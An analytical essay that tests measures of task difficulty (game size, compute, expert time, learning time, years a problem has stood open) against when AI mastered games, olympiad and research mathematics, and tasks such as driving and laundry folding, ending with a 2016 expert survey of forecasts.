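Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 rating points. A rating of zero means perfect play, and the compute needed to reach it grows about sevenfold each time the board gets one cell wider.

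| Board | Ways to fill the cells, at most | Operations needed for perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 2 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 × 5 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹² |
| 7 × 7 | 2 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9 × 9 | 4 × 10³⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The largest board has 10³⁴ times as many possible positions as the smallest and requires about 10⁵ times as much compute. Both measures rank the boards in the same order, but only required compute could be used to set a sensible budget.

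Jones then fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and used it to predict the results on larger ones. The error shrank exponentially as he added boards to the fit. All the training took only about 500 hours on a single graphics card. Jones cautioned that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex, with its simple rules. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, and notes that developers can use such curves to choose a compute budget before training.

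The formula estimates how much compute a task needs but not when AI will master it. Extended to a 13 × 13 Hex board, it gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, one four-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used in 2017. Yet programs didn't overtake people on large Hex boards until 2020. The computing had been affordable for years, but the method was new and few researchers were working on Hex.

Forecasters would also need small versions of the tasks they care about. Some tasks, such as playing Hex or sorting a list, are easy to scale down. Nobody knows what a small version of running a hospital ward would be, or whether a model that learned it would be doing the same kind of work.

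### One method, three games

Researchers took 19 years to get from beating the chess champion to beating a leading Go professional, but they changed methods in between. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) removed that difference by training a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, with almost identical settings and the same hardware, including 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate practice games. They trained each copy for 700,000 steps and recorded when it overtook a champion program: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi, and in Go the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

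| | Chess | Shogi | Go | Rank correlation with year of mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI beat a leading human | 1997 | 2012 | 2016 | |
| Hours to overtake the champion program | 4 | 2 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Training steps to overtake it | 300,000 | 110,000 | 74,000 | −1 |
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days | 1 |

Whether computing needs match the historical order depends on which row of the table is used. Total training time matches it exactly, but it is the least meaningful of the three measures. Training lasted 700,000 steps in every game, so the total mostly reflects how long the computers took to play practice games. The number of steps needed to overtake the champion program gives exactly the reverse order. With only three games, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of matching the historical order, so even a perfect match is weak evidence.

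The training hours are the closest measure of the compute each game required, and AlphaZero needed fewer for shogi than for chess. That is partly because its opponents were not equally strong. Stockfish came from a line of chess programs that had kept improving for two decades after beating the human champion, while shogi programs had only recently beaten their human champion. A fair comparison would measure how long AlphaZero took to reach the level of the best human in each game. The Go figure is also uncertain, since the preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), gave eight hours instead of 30.

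If we take the published hours at face value, Go needed 7.5 times as much computing as chess, or 2.9 doublings. If the computing available to researchers doubled every two years, programs would have mastered Go about six years after chess. The actual gap was more than three times as long.

The gap was longer because Deep Blue could make up for crude chess knowledge with fast search, which didn't work in Go. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, and relied instead on what it had learned in training.

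Jones measured the trade-off between training compute and playing compute in Hex. With ten times as much compute in training, a program could play equally well with about one fifteenth as much compute during the game. So the compute a task requires isn't a single number, even for one method and one standard of performance. Developers have made the same trade-off with language models since 2024, when they began letting the models reason at length before answering. Astral Codex Ten links this change to a jump in time horizons, which a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed.

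### Budgets that jump

A compute forecast also depends on how much developers will spend, and that trend has changed twice. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) counted the operations used to train well-known systems since 1959. Until 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, in line with the falling price of hardware. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, mainly because researchers learned to use many chips at once and found people willing to pay for them.

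Training AlexNet in 2012 took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Mastering Go from self-play alone took AlphaGo Zero 1.6 × 10²³, which is 18.4 doublings higher. A forecaster who knew both figures in 2012 and assumed that training compute would double every two years would have predicted mastery in 2049, but AlphaGo Zero achieved it in 2017.

A forecaster who extended OpenAI's trend in 2018 would have made the opposite mistake and expected too much growth. Carey calculated that at that pace, the cost of the largest training run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would go from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero to more than $20 billion within five years, about as much as Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development. He concluded that the trend had to end within 3.5 to 10 years, and it ended sooner. Google trained PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, with 2.5 × 10²⁴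 operations, about 16 times as many as AlphaGo Zero, whereas OpenAI's trend implied about 60,000 times as many.

Training compute is also a flawed measure of difficulty because budgets grow over time. Later milestones tend to use more compute whatever the task, so a chart of milestones against training compute will show a clear trend even if the tasks were all equally hard, and the year would predict the milestones about as well.

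Comparing systems from about the same time removes most of this effect. The first version of DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, used 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations in 2013, 1/200 of what AlexNet used a year earlier. Under the old trend of doubling every two years, researchers would have had enough computing for DQN by the late 1990s, about 15 years before AlexNet, but they did not yet have the method.

### When success becomes affordable

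Compute can be useful for forecasting even if it doesn't give exact dates. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the foundation where Cotra worked, defended her report on his blog, Cold Takes, by pointing to conclusions that hold despite errors in her estimates. He argued that developers would probably soon train models comparable in size to the human brain, and that at the rates she assumed, even some of her most extreme compute levels would probably become affordable this century.

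This kind of argument has held up well against the view that hardware didn't matter. In the 1970s John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought they were at least a million times too slow. Computer vision improved sharply around 2012 because researchers ran old ideas on faster hardware, which supported Moravec's view.

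Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticized Cotra's forecast because he expected new methods to make its estimates irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review of the forecast, repeats his challenge to play Go at a professional level using only 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. By early 2026 no new method had changed the field that much, and progress had come mostly from more computing and steadily better algorithms. But he had also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and find them sooner. That argument supported an earlier date than Cotra's, and so far the evidence has shifted in that direction.

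Cotra's approach can be read as giving a rough upper limit on the compute a task needs, since training one enormous model with known methods is about the least efficient way to succeed. Better algorithms lower the requirement, so developers reach it sooner. Suppose a task needs 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training run today. If the compute used in the largest runs grows 3.6 times a year and algorithms don't improve, developers will reach the requirement in 5.4 years. If algorithms also cut the requirement to a third each year, as they have done recently at the frontier, it will take 2.9 years. A forecaster who measured algorithmic progress on an old, easy task would expect a wait closer to 5.4 years.

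## Mathematics problems, from contests to famous conjectures

Mathematics is the hardest test of difficulty measures based on human performance, because its problems range from those people solve in a few minutes to those that have defeated them for more than a century. Most solutions can be checked, and a program can check even a very long proof if it is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Ease of checking therefore explains little about the order in which AI solves these problems.

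### Rating a problem nobody can time

The obvious measure of a contest problem's difficulty is the share of contestants who solve it. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives about 600 pupils six problems over two days, each worth up to seven points. In 2025 only six of 630 contestants solved problem 6, and 569 scored nothing on it, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). By the Elo formula, odds of 624 to 6 put the problem about 800 points above a typical contestant. The share is known only after the contest, and it also reflects the exam's format, since contestants have four and a half hours for three problems and often run out of time on the last.

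An expert can rate a problem's difficulty as soon as she reads it. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems in steps of five up to 50 on his *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen 2025). A 25 is the lowest rating at which members of a top country's team might conceivably struggle. He has given a 50 to only three IMO problems since 2000, including problem 6 of 2025.

Neither method works for research problems, which only a few specialists understand. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark sorts these problems into tiers by how much training and effort they seem to require.

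| Tier | Level | Problems at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard undergraduate or Olympiad problems | 300 in Tiers 1–3 |
| 2 | Advanced graduate study | |
| 3 | Early doctoral research | |
| 4 | A short research project | 50 |

Each FrontierMath tier is a guess at how long an expert would need to solve its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days. Professors and postdocs spent weeks on the research behind each Tier 4 problem. The closest anyone came to measuring solving times was a 2025 contest in which Epoch AI gave eight teams four and a half hours for 23 problems. The average team solved 19%, which gives little indication of how long the rest would have taken.

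The number of years a famous conjecture has been open is the only available measure of how long it takes mathematicians to solve. It is a lower limit on the time they need, in calendar years instead of hours of work.

### Olympiad results, problem by problem

The problems are new each year. The table lists the 2025 ratings alongside the problems that experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved that year. For 2026, it gives the share of available points won by two national teams. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) lists one team's points, and the IMO publishes the same table for the other team.

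| Problem | 2025 rating | AI in 2025 | Points won by two teams in 2026 | Best AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved | 93% | Solved |
| 2 | 20 | Solved | 43% | Solved |
| 3 | 25 | Solved | 17% | Solved |
| 4 | 15 | Solved | 76% | Solved |
| 5 | 15 | Solved | 73% | Solved |
| 6 | 50 | Failed | 8% | Solved |

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the difficulty ratings and the share of contestants who solved each problem both ranked the one problem that AI failed as the hardest. A random ranking would have had a one in six chance of doing the same. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the exam was unusually lopsided, with five problems rated 25 or lower and none between 25 and 50. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five.

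The ratings were worse predictors for other systems. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 but failed one rated 35. None of the models released to the public before the 2025 contest solved problem 1, the easiest for people, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, the hardest of the five. Problem 1 concerns lines covering a triangle of points, and a person can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's proof covers this step in one sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra.

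The 2026 contest had 666 contestants, seven of whom got full marks. AI systems also got full marks for the first time, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Because these systems solved every problem, their results can't show whether AI solves problems in order of their difficulty ratings. In one year, AI went from failing a problem rated 50 to solving a complete paper.

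The standard for a gold medal varies from year to year because the organisers set the cut-off after marking. AlphaProof and a companion system scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. The IMO's *Results* show that 28 points would have won gold in 2015, 2017 and 2021, but that gold required 35 in 2025, the score the two companies' models achieved.

### FrontierMath tier by tier

| | At launch | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
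|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Under 2% (November 2024) | 29% | 50% | – |
| Tier 4 | 6% (July 2025) | 13% | 38% | 97.6% |

The autumn scores are from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the lower tiers and GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, and both early 2026 scores are from GPT-5.4 Pro. The 97.6% is from GPT-6 Astra. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

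The tiers predicted the order correctly, since models always did better overall on the lower ones, but the delay was shorter than the tiers suggested. Scores on Tiers 1–3 passed 38% between autumn 2025 and early 2026, so Tier 4 was less than about six months behind. The order is doubtful on the problems whose solutions Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has many of the other solutions. On the withheld problems, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the lower tiers and 55% on Tier 4. This may be chance, since only 20 of the withheld problems are in Tier 4.

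An audit in June 2026 found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Some problems had looked harder than they were, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key has an error. The jump from 38% to 97.6% is therefore partly due to the corrections, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had also scored 83.0% and 90.2% on the corrected set.

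Expert time fits these results badly. Astra succeeds half the time on software tasks that take an expert about 40 hours. With a β of 0.8, METR's curve predicts 97.6% success only on tasks that take an expert about 23 minutes. But Astra reached that score on mathematics problems that take specialists days, so an hour of expert work in this kind of mathematics was much easier for it than an hour in software.

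### Forecasts for MATH, the Olympiad and FrontierMath

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. When it came out in 2021, a doctoral student in computer science who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time IMO gold medallist scored 90%. The best model scored 6.9%. That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict future scores. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, scored 50.3% in June 2022.

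Forecasters also expected AI to win Olympiad gold later than it did. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by then. AI won gold in 2025 but didn't solve the hardest problem, as he defined it, so he was right to rank gold as more likely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had put success at another contest, the Putnam, decades away.

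| Milestone | Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH | Professional forecasters | 2021 | 2025 | June 2022 |
| IMO gold | Strong forecasters, median | 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
| IMO gold | AI experts, median | 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Perfect IMO score | Alexander Wang, contestant | 2025 | Even chance in 2026 | July 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 3 | Terence Tao, mathematician | 2024 | Would resist "for several years" | Tier 4 fell within 22 months |
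| Hardest Tier 4 problems | Epoch AI | 2025 | Some might last decades | September 2026 |

Tao's remark appears in AI World, alongside UCLA mathematician Igor Pak's guess that some FrontierMath problems would resist AI for 50 years. Traders on the prediction market Manifold made better forecasts. A 2025 copy of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* lists related markets where traders gave AI a 2% chance of scoring above 80% on FrontierMath in 2025 and a 55% chance of scoring above 85% before 2028.

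The mathematicians were right that the problems were hard for people, but they wrongly assumed that AI would need years to make progress that takes people years. Wang had much less progress to predict, because AI had already solved five of the six problems when he made his forecast.

### Years open as a measure

There is a simple way to turn a conjecture's age into a forecast. If nothing is known except that it has stood open for t years, assume that the present is a random moment in its life. The chance that somebody settles it in the next s years is then

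s ÷ (t + s)

At the end of 2024 the Riemann hypothesis was 165 years old, so this rule gave it a 2 ÷ 167, or 1.2%, chance of being resolved within two years. The unit distance conjecture, at 78 years old, had a 2.5% chance, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, at 25, had a 7.4% chance. All three were resolved in 2026. This is weak evidence against the rule, because anyone can pick out resolved problems to which it gave low odds. But the rule assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, and AI changed both the number of attempts and who was making them.

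A conjecture's age also doesn't measure how much work it has received. A conjecture open for 90 years that one person studies for a month each decade has had nine months of work, while one that occupies 20 people full time receives 100 person-years of work in five years. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom 2026), Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, notes that many of the ones AI solved were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until his website listed them, and slight changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them.

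### The conjectures AI settled in 2026

| Problem | Claim or question | Posed | Years open | Settled in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n | 1946 | 80 | 20 May | False |
| Jacobian conjecture | A polynomial map that can be undone near every point can be undone everywhere | 1939 | 87 | 19 July | False |
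| Erdős problem 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | 1931 | 95 | By 1 September | False |
| Navier–Stokes | Do the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions? | 1934 | 92 | September | Settled |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | The logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time | 1999 | 27 | October | False |
| Riemann hypothesis | The zeros of the zeta function that govern the spacing of primes lie on one line | 1859 | 167 | 20 November | True |

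Erdős problem 1 is the easiest to try by hand. Every subset of 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum, and the same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that in any such list of n positive whole numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes if the list is long enough.

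For the four best-known problems (unit distance, Jacobian, Exponential Time and Riemann), the rank correlation between the problems' ages and the order in which AI settled them is 0.4. Nine of the 24 possible orders give a correlation at least that high. For all six problems, the correlation is 0.37 if the age of the Navier–Stokes problem is counted from Jean Leray's work in 1934, and 0.14 if it is counted from 2000, when it became one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

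Age may have been a misleading measure of difficulty because four of the six claims were false. If most specialists believe a conjecture, they spend decades trying to prove it, and every failed proof adds to its reputation for difficulty, even though a counterexample can be short. Tao noted in July 2026 that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

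Solution length varied enormously. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the unit distance proof is 18 pages long, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result from scratch. The Riemann proof, by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude, took 17 million lines, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero 2026). As with solved games, a forecaster can't measure the length of a solution before it exists.

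Fame predicted the order in which the problems were settled slightly better than age did. The most famous problem was settled last, but Navier–Stokes, which carries the same million-dollar prize, was settled before the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has no prize and is little known outside computer science. Both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's version came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

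These dates also depend on when somebody tried the problems. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, including several of Erdős's, that an internal version of Astra had found. Alpöge then gave the same ten to Claude Fable, which was already on sale, and had five solutions within a day. OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, though without spending much on each, and that AI had not yet solved a Millennium problem. Navier–Stokes, which is one of the Millennium problems, was solved the next month.

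### Expert ratings of open problems

FrontierMath Erdős tests expert judgement with less of this selection problem, because Bloom fixed the list before the benchmark run, and Adamczewski and Bloom reported the result for every problem on it. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems then open, looking for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones. But other AI systems had already tried many Erdős problems, so some of those easiest for AI had probably been solved before he chose. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to deliver a proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

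Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts and bigger budgets.

| Erdős problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Bloom judged all 68 problems difficult, and nothing about his selection separates the five from the other 63. Yet Astra solved one problem on every attempt, for as little as $47, and failed 172 completed attempts at 56 of the others. An expert's rating can therefore identify a group of problems that AI will rarely solve, but it has not ranked the problems within that group. METR's curve would predict a 3% success rate for tasks that take an expert about 3,200 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the curve's data, and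 mathematicians have probably spent longer than that on most of these problems.

Whether a problem needs new theory might matter more. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) observes that even the best AI results up to July 2026 applied known techniques. It adds that nobody can tell in advance which problems need more than known techniques, so the need for new theory can't yet serve as a difficulty measure.

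### Problems still open

By September 2026, Astra had not resolved 63 of Bloom's 68 conjectures. One of these is the happy ending problem of 1935, which is to find how many points in a plane guarantee a convex polygon of a given size. Another is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart match. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. Erdős offered $5,000 for a third unresolved conjecture, about evenly spaced numbers. That was ten times his prize for problem 1, so his estimate of difficulty agrees with the outcome for that pair.

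The Jacobian counterexample works in three dimensions and leaves the two-dimensional case open. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, is open too. It dates from 1971, 112 years after the Riemann hypothesis.

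## All the measures on one list of milestones

Most tests so far have scored each difficulty measure on tasks that suited it, such as game size on games and expert time on software. A fair comparison needs one list of tasks for all the measures, and the forecaster has to fix the rule for making that list before she sees any scores. Otherwise she can pick tasks that favour whichever measure she likes.

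### Choosing twelve tasks

Three rules produce the list.

1. Half the tasks are games. They come from the table of game sizes, leaving out Go-Moku, Renju and limit poker, whose dates mark a solution or near-solution instead of a win over people. That leaves checkers, Othello, chess, shogi, Go and backgammon.
2. The other half consists of one task each for seeing, hearing, getting about, handling objects, formal reasoning and long independent work. The six are recognising objects in photographs, transcribing speech, driving on public roads, folding laundry, contest mathematics and a day-long software task.
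3. A task that AI has not mastered stays on the list and ranks last.

These rules still leave some choice. For example, driving represents mobility, but climbing stairs would have worked equally well. Programs eventually won at all six games, so Narayanan's objection to hand-picked examples applies to this list too.

### Dating the tasks outside games

| Task | Standard | Mastered | Source of the date |
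|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | Fewer errors than a practised person | February 2015 | Microsoft's ImageNet score |
| Transcribing speech | As few errors as professional transcribers, on phone calls | October 2016 | Microsoft's test results |
| Driving on public roads | Driverless taxis open to the public | October 2020 | Waymo's launch near Phoenix |
| Contest mathematics | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | Google's and OpenAI's scores |
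| Day-long software task | 50% time horizon of at least eight hours | February 2026 | METR's measurements |
| Folding laundry | As well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | Not yet | – |

Most of these dates depend on the standard. Microsoft's speech system got 5.9% of the words wrong on a set of recorded phone calls, the same as professional transcribers. IBM then had people transcribe the calls more carefully and measured a human error rate of 5.1%, which Microsoft matched in August 2017, ten months after its 5.9% result.

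The standard for mastery matters much more for driving. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots can do without human control, says that self-driving cars are widely deployed but that navigation robots still work under geographical limits. If mastery meant driving anywhere a licensed person can, AI would not have reached it.

The software date comes from Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was about 12 hours. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, enough to put Opus 4.6 just under eight hours. Later models passed eight hours within months, so the year is 2026 either way. Changing the scoring could matter more, because METR also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

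Laundry is the only task on the list that AI has not mastered. In 2022 a two-armed research robot called SpeedFolding could fold 30 to 40 garments an hour, up from three to six for earlier robots, according to NPR (2022). Four years later the company XYZ halved its robot's folding time to about 25 seconds, with a 96% success rate, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026). That is about 144 folds an hour, roughly two doublings since SpeedFolding, although the two robots faced different tests.

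The best-documented comparison with a human worker uses towels, which are easier to fold than clothes. A robot from the French startup Gobano folded white towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry and succeeded 99.5% of the time, but at only 68% of a human worker's rate, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *Robots are finally folding towels*. In autumn 2026 the American company Sunday tested its Memo robot on clothes in 20 homes that were new to it. Memo folded 1,860 garments, and people controlled it remotely for only 0.2% of the working time, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* ("Nearly 2,000 garments folded! The robot built by Chinese PhDs has really gone to work in homes"). Sunday's results don't include a comparison with a shop worker's speed.

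A looser standard would bring laundry closer to mastery. Epoch AI lets the robot take ten times as long as an average person, and on that basis rates folding as validated in the laboratory, one step short of pilot deployment. Laundry would be further from mastery if the robot had to do the whole job, from carrying the basket to the washing machine through to ironing. No robot does that reliably, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026).

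### The values

The next table lists tasks in the order AI mastered them, so a measure that predicted the order perfectly would never decrease down its column, ignoring empty cells. The two game sizes are given as powers of ten.

| Task | Mastered | State-space size | Game-tree size | Human range (classes) | Learning time | Expert time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1993 | 19 | 144 | 10 | Ten years | | |
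| Checkers | 1994 | 21 | 31 | 10 | Ten years | | |
| Othello | 1997 | 28 | 58 | | Ten years | | |
| Chess | 1997 | 46 | 123 | 11 | Ten years | | |
| Shogi | 2012 | 71 | 226 | 14 | Ten years | | |
| Photographs | 2015 | | | | A day or less | Under a minute | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Go | 2016 | 170 | 360 | 25 | Ten years | | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Speech | 2016 | | | | Tens of hours | 20 minutes | |
| Driving | 2020 | | | | Tens of hours | 20 minutes | |
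| Contest mathematics | 2025 | | | | Ten years | 90 minutes | |
| Software task | 2026 | | | | Five years | 8 hours | |
| Laundry | Not yet | | | | A day or less | 20 minutes | |

For the games, the dates and standards are those in the table of game sizes.

The rating gap shrinks as programs improve, so it isn't a fixed value for each task. The table instead uses the human range, measured in Mérő's classes of skill.

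Learning time is the time from a person's first lesson until they reach the standard in the table. The values are rough, especially for Othello and backgammon, where some people reach the top faster than in chess.

The table leaves expert time blank for games because the tournament clock sets it, and the same two people can play chess for five minutes or five hours. For the other tasks, expert time depends on what counts as one instance. The table uses one photograph, one five-minute phone call (which takes about four times as long to transcribe as to hear), one taxi ride, one load of washing and one Olympiad problem. The 20 minutes for a load of washing is a dry cleaner's estimate quoted by NPR.

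Training compute has only two entries, too few to test whether it predicts the order in which AI reached the milestones. The entries are for the nearest systems with published figures, AlexNet (2012) and AlphaGo Zero (2017). Deep Blue and Chinook relied mainly on search and hand-built knowledge, so they involved little training, and AI companies have not published figures for the systems of 2025 and 2026.

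### Rank correlations

Here is the working for state-space size. Othello and chess share a year, so each gets rank 3.5 for mastery.

| Game | Rank by size | Rank by mastery | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Othello | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chess | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shogi | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Go | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 0.5, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 0.5 ÷ (6 × 35), or 0.986. The next table gives the result for each measure and how much it changes after one change to a task or a standard. Learning time has a seven-way tie, which distorts the short formula, so its figures are ordinary correlations between the two sets of ranks.

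| Measure | Tasks with a value | Correlation | One change | Correlation after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space size | 6 | 0.986 | Add limit poker | 0.45 |
| Game-tree size | 6 | 0.64 | Leave out backgammon | 0.975 |
| Human range | 5 | 0.975 | Date shogi from 2017, when a program beat a reigning Meijin | 0.87 |
| Learning time | 12 | −0.59 | Leave out laundry | −0.47 |
| Expert time | 6 | 0.64 | Time one shirt instead of a load | 0.26 |

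State-space size did best, but only on games. On the five games that also have a human range, its correlation is exactly 1, against 0.975 for the human range and 0.7 for game-tree size. Learning time can't separate those five games, because they all take about ten years to master.

Learning time, meaning how long people take to learn a task, is the only measure with a value for every task. AI tended to master the tasks that take people longest first, as Moravec would have expected, but this is mostly because researchers started with board games, which take people years to master. Among the six tasks outside games, the correlation between learning time and the order in which AI mastered them is 0.21. Excluding laundry raises it to 0.87 for the remaining five, which supports the common-sense view that AI first masters the skills people learn quickly.

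Laundry has a similar effect on the correlation for expert time, which rises from 0.64 to 0.97 when laundry is left out. The correlation is 0.74 if laundry counts as mastered in 2026, on the grounds that Memo now folds clothes in people's homes. It is 0.34 if laundry stays unmastered and the driving milestone requires a car that can drive anywhere.

### How little this proves

The correlation of 0.64 for expert time is very weak evidence because it rests on only six tasks. If expert time had no connection with the order of mastery, a correlation that large would turn up about one time in ten. The result for learning time, on 12 tasks, is right at the usual 5% threshold, and the correlation changes sign when the games are removed.

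Chance is unlikely to explain the result on state-space size, since only two of the 720 possible orders of the six games fit that well. But adding one small card game cuts the correlation in half. The result supports only the claim that size tracked the order in which AI mastered these six games, and it gives no reason to expect the same of the next game.

The measures also can't be ranked against each other on this evidence. State-space size and expert time were scored on entirely different tasks. Expert time could score anywhere from 0.26 to 0.97 depending on the choice of tasks, standards and unit of work, even if every number used were accurate.

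### What researchers expected in 2016

Specialists' forecasts provide a baseline, since a measure that predicts worse than they do is of little use. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes a survey that Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three collaborators ran in May and June of that year. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied.

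The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covered 32 milestones, and a random group of at least 24 respondents considered each one. A milestone counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Grace and her colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year when the average reached 50%.

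The answers depended on how the question was asked. When researchers were asked for the year by which AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song, their median answer was ten years away. When they were asked for the chance of it happening within ten years, their median answer was 27.5%. The survey averaged the results from the two questions. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74 years.

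The table shows five of the milestones, with the forecasts counted from mid-2016.

| Milestone | Median years | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | Early 2020 | July 2019 | Half a year too late |
| Folding laundry | 5.6 | Early 2022 | Not by December 2026 | Nearly five years too early, so far |
| StarCraft II, beating the best players at least half the time | 6 | Mid-2022 | December 2018 | Three and a half years too late |
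| Transcribing accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 7.8 | Spring 2024 | September 2022 | A year and a half too late |
| Putnam contest, as well as the best entrants | 33.8 | 2050 | November 2025 | 24 years too late |

For three of these outcomes, no system took exactly the test the survey described. The poker date is that of Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em but never entered the World Series. The speech date is the release of OpenAI's Whisper. Researchers later found that its largest version recognized speech better than British listeners in every kind of interference they tested except pub noise.

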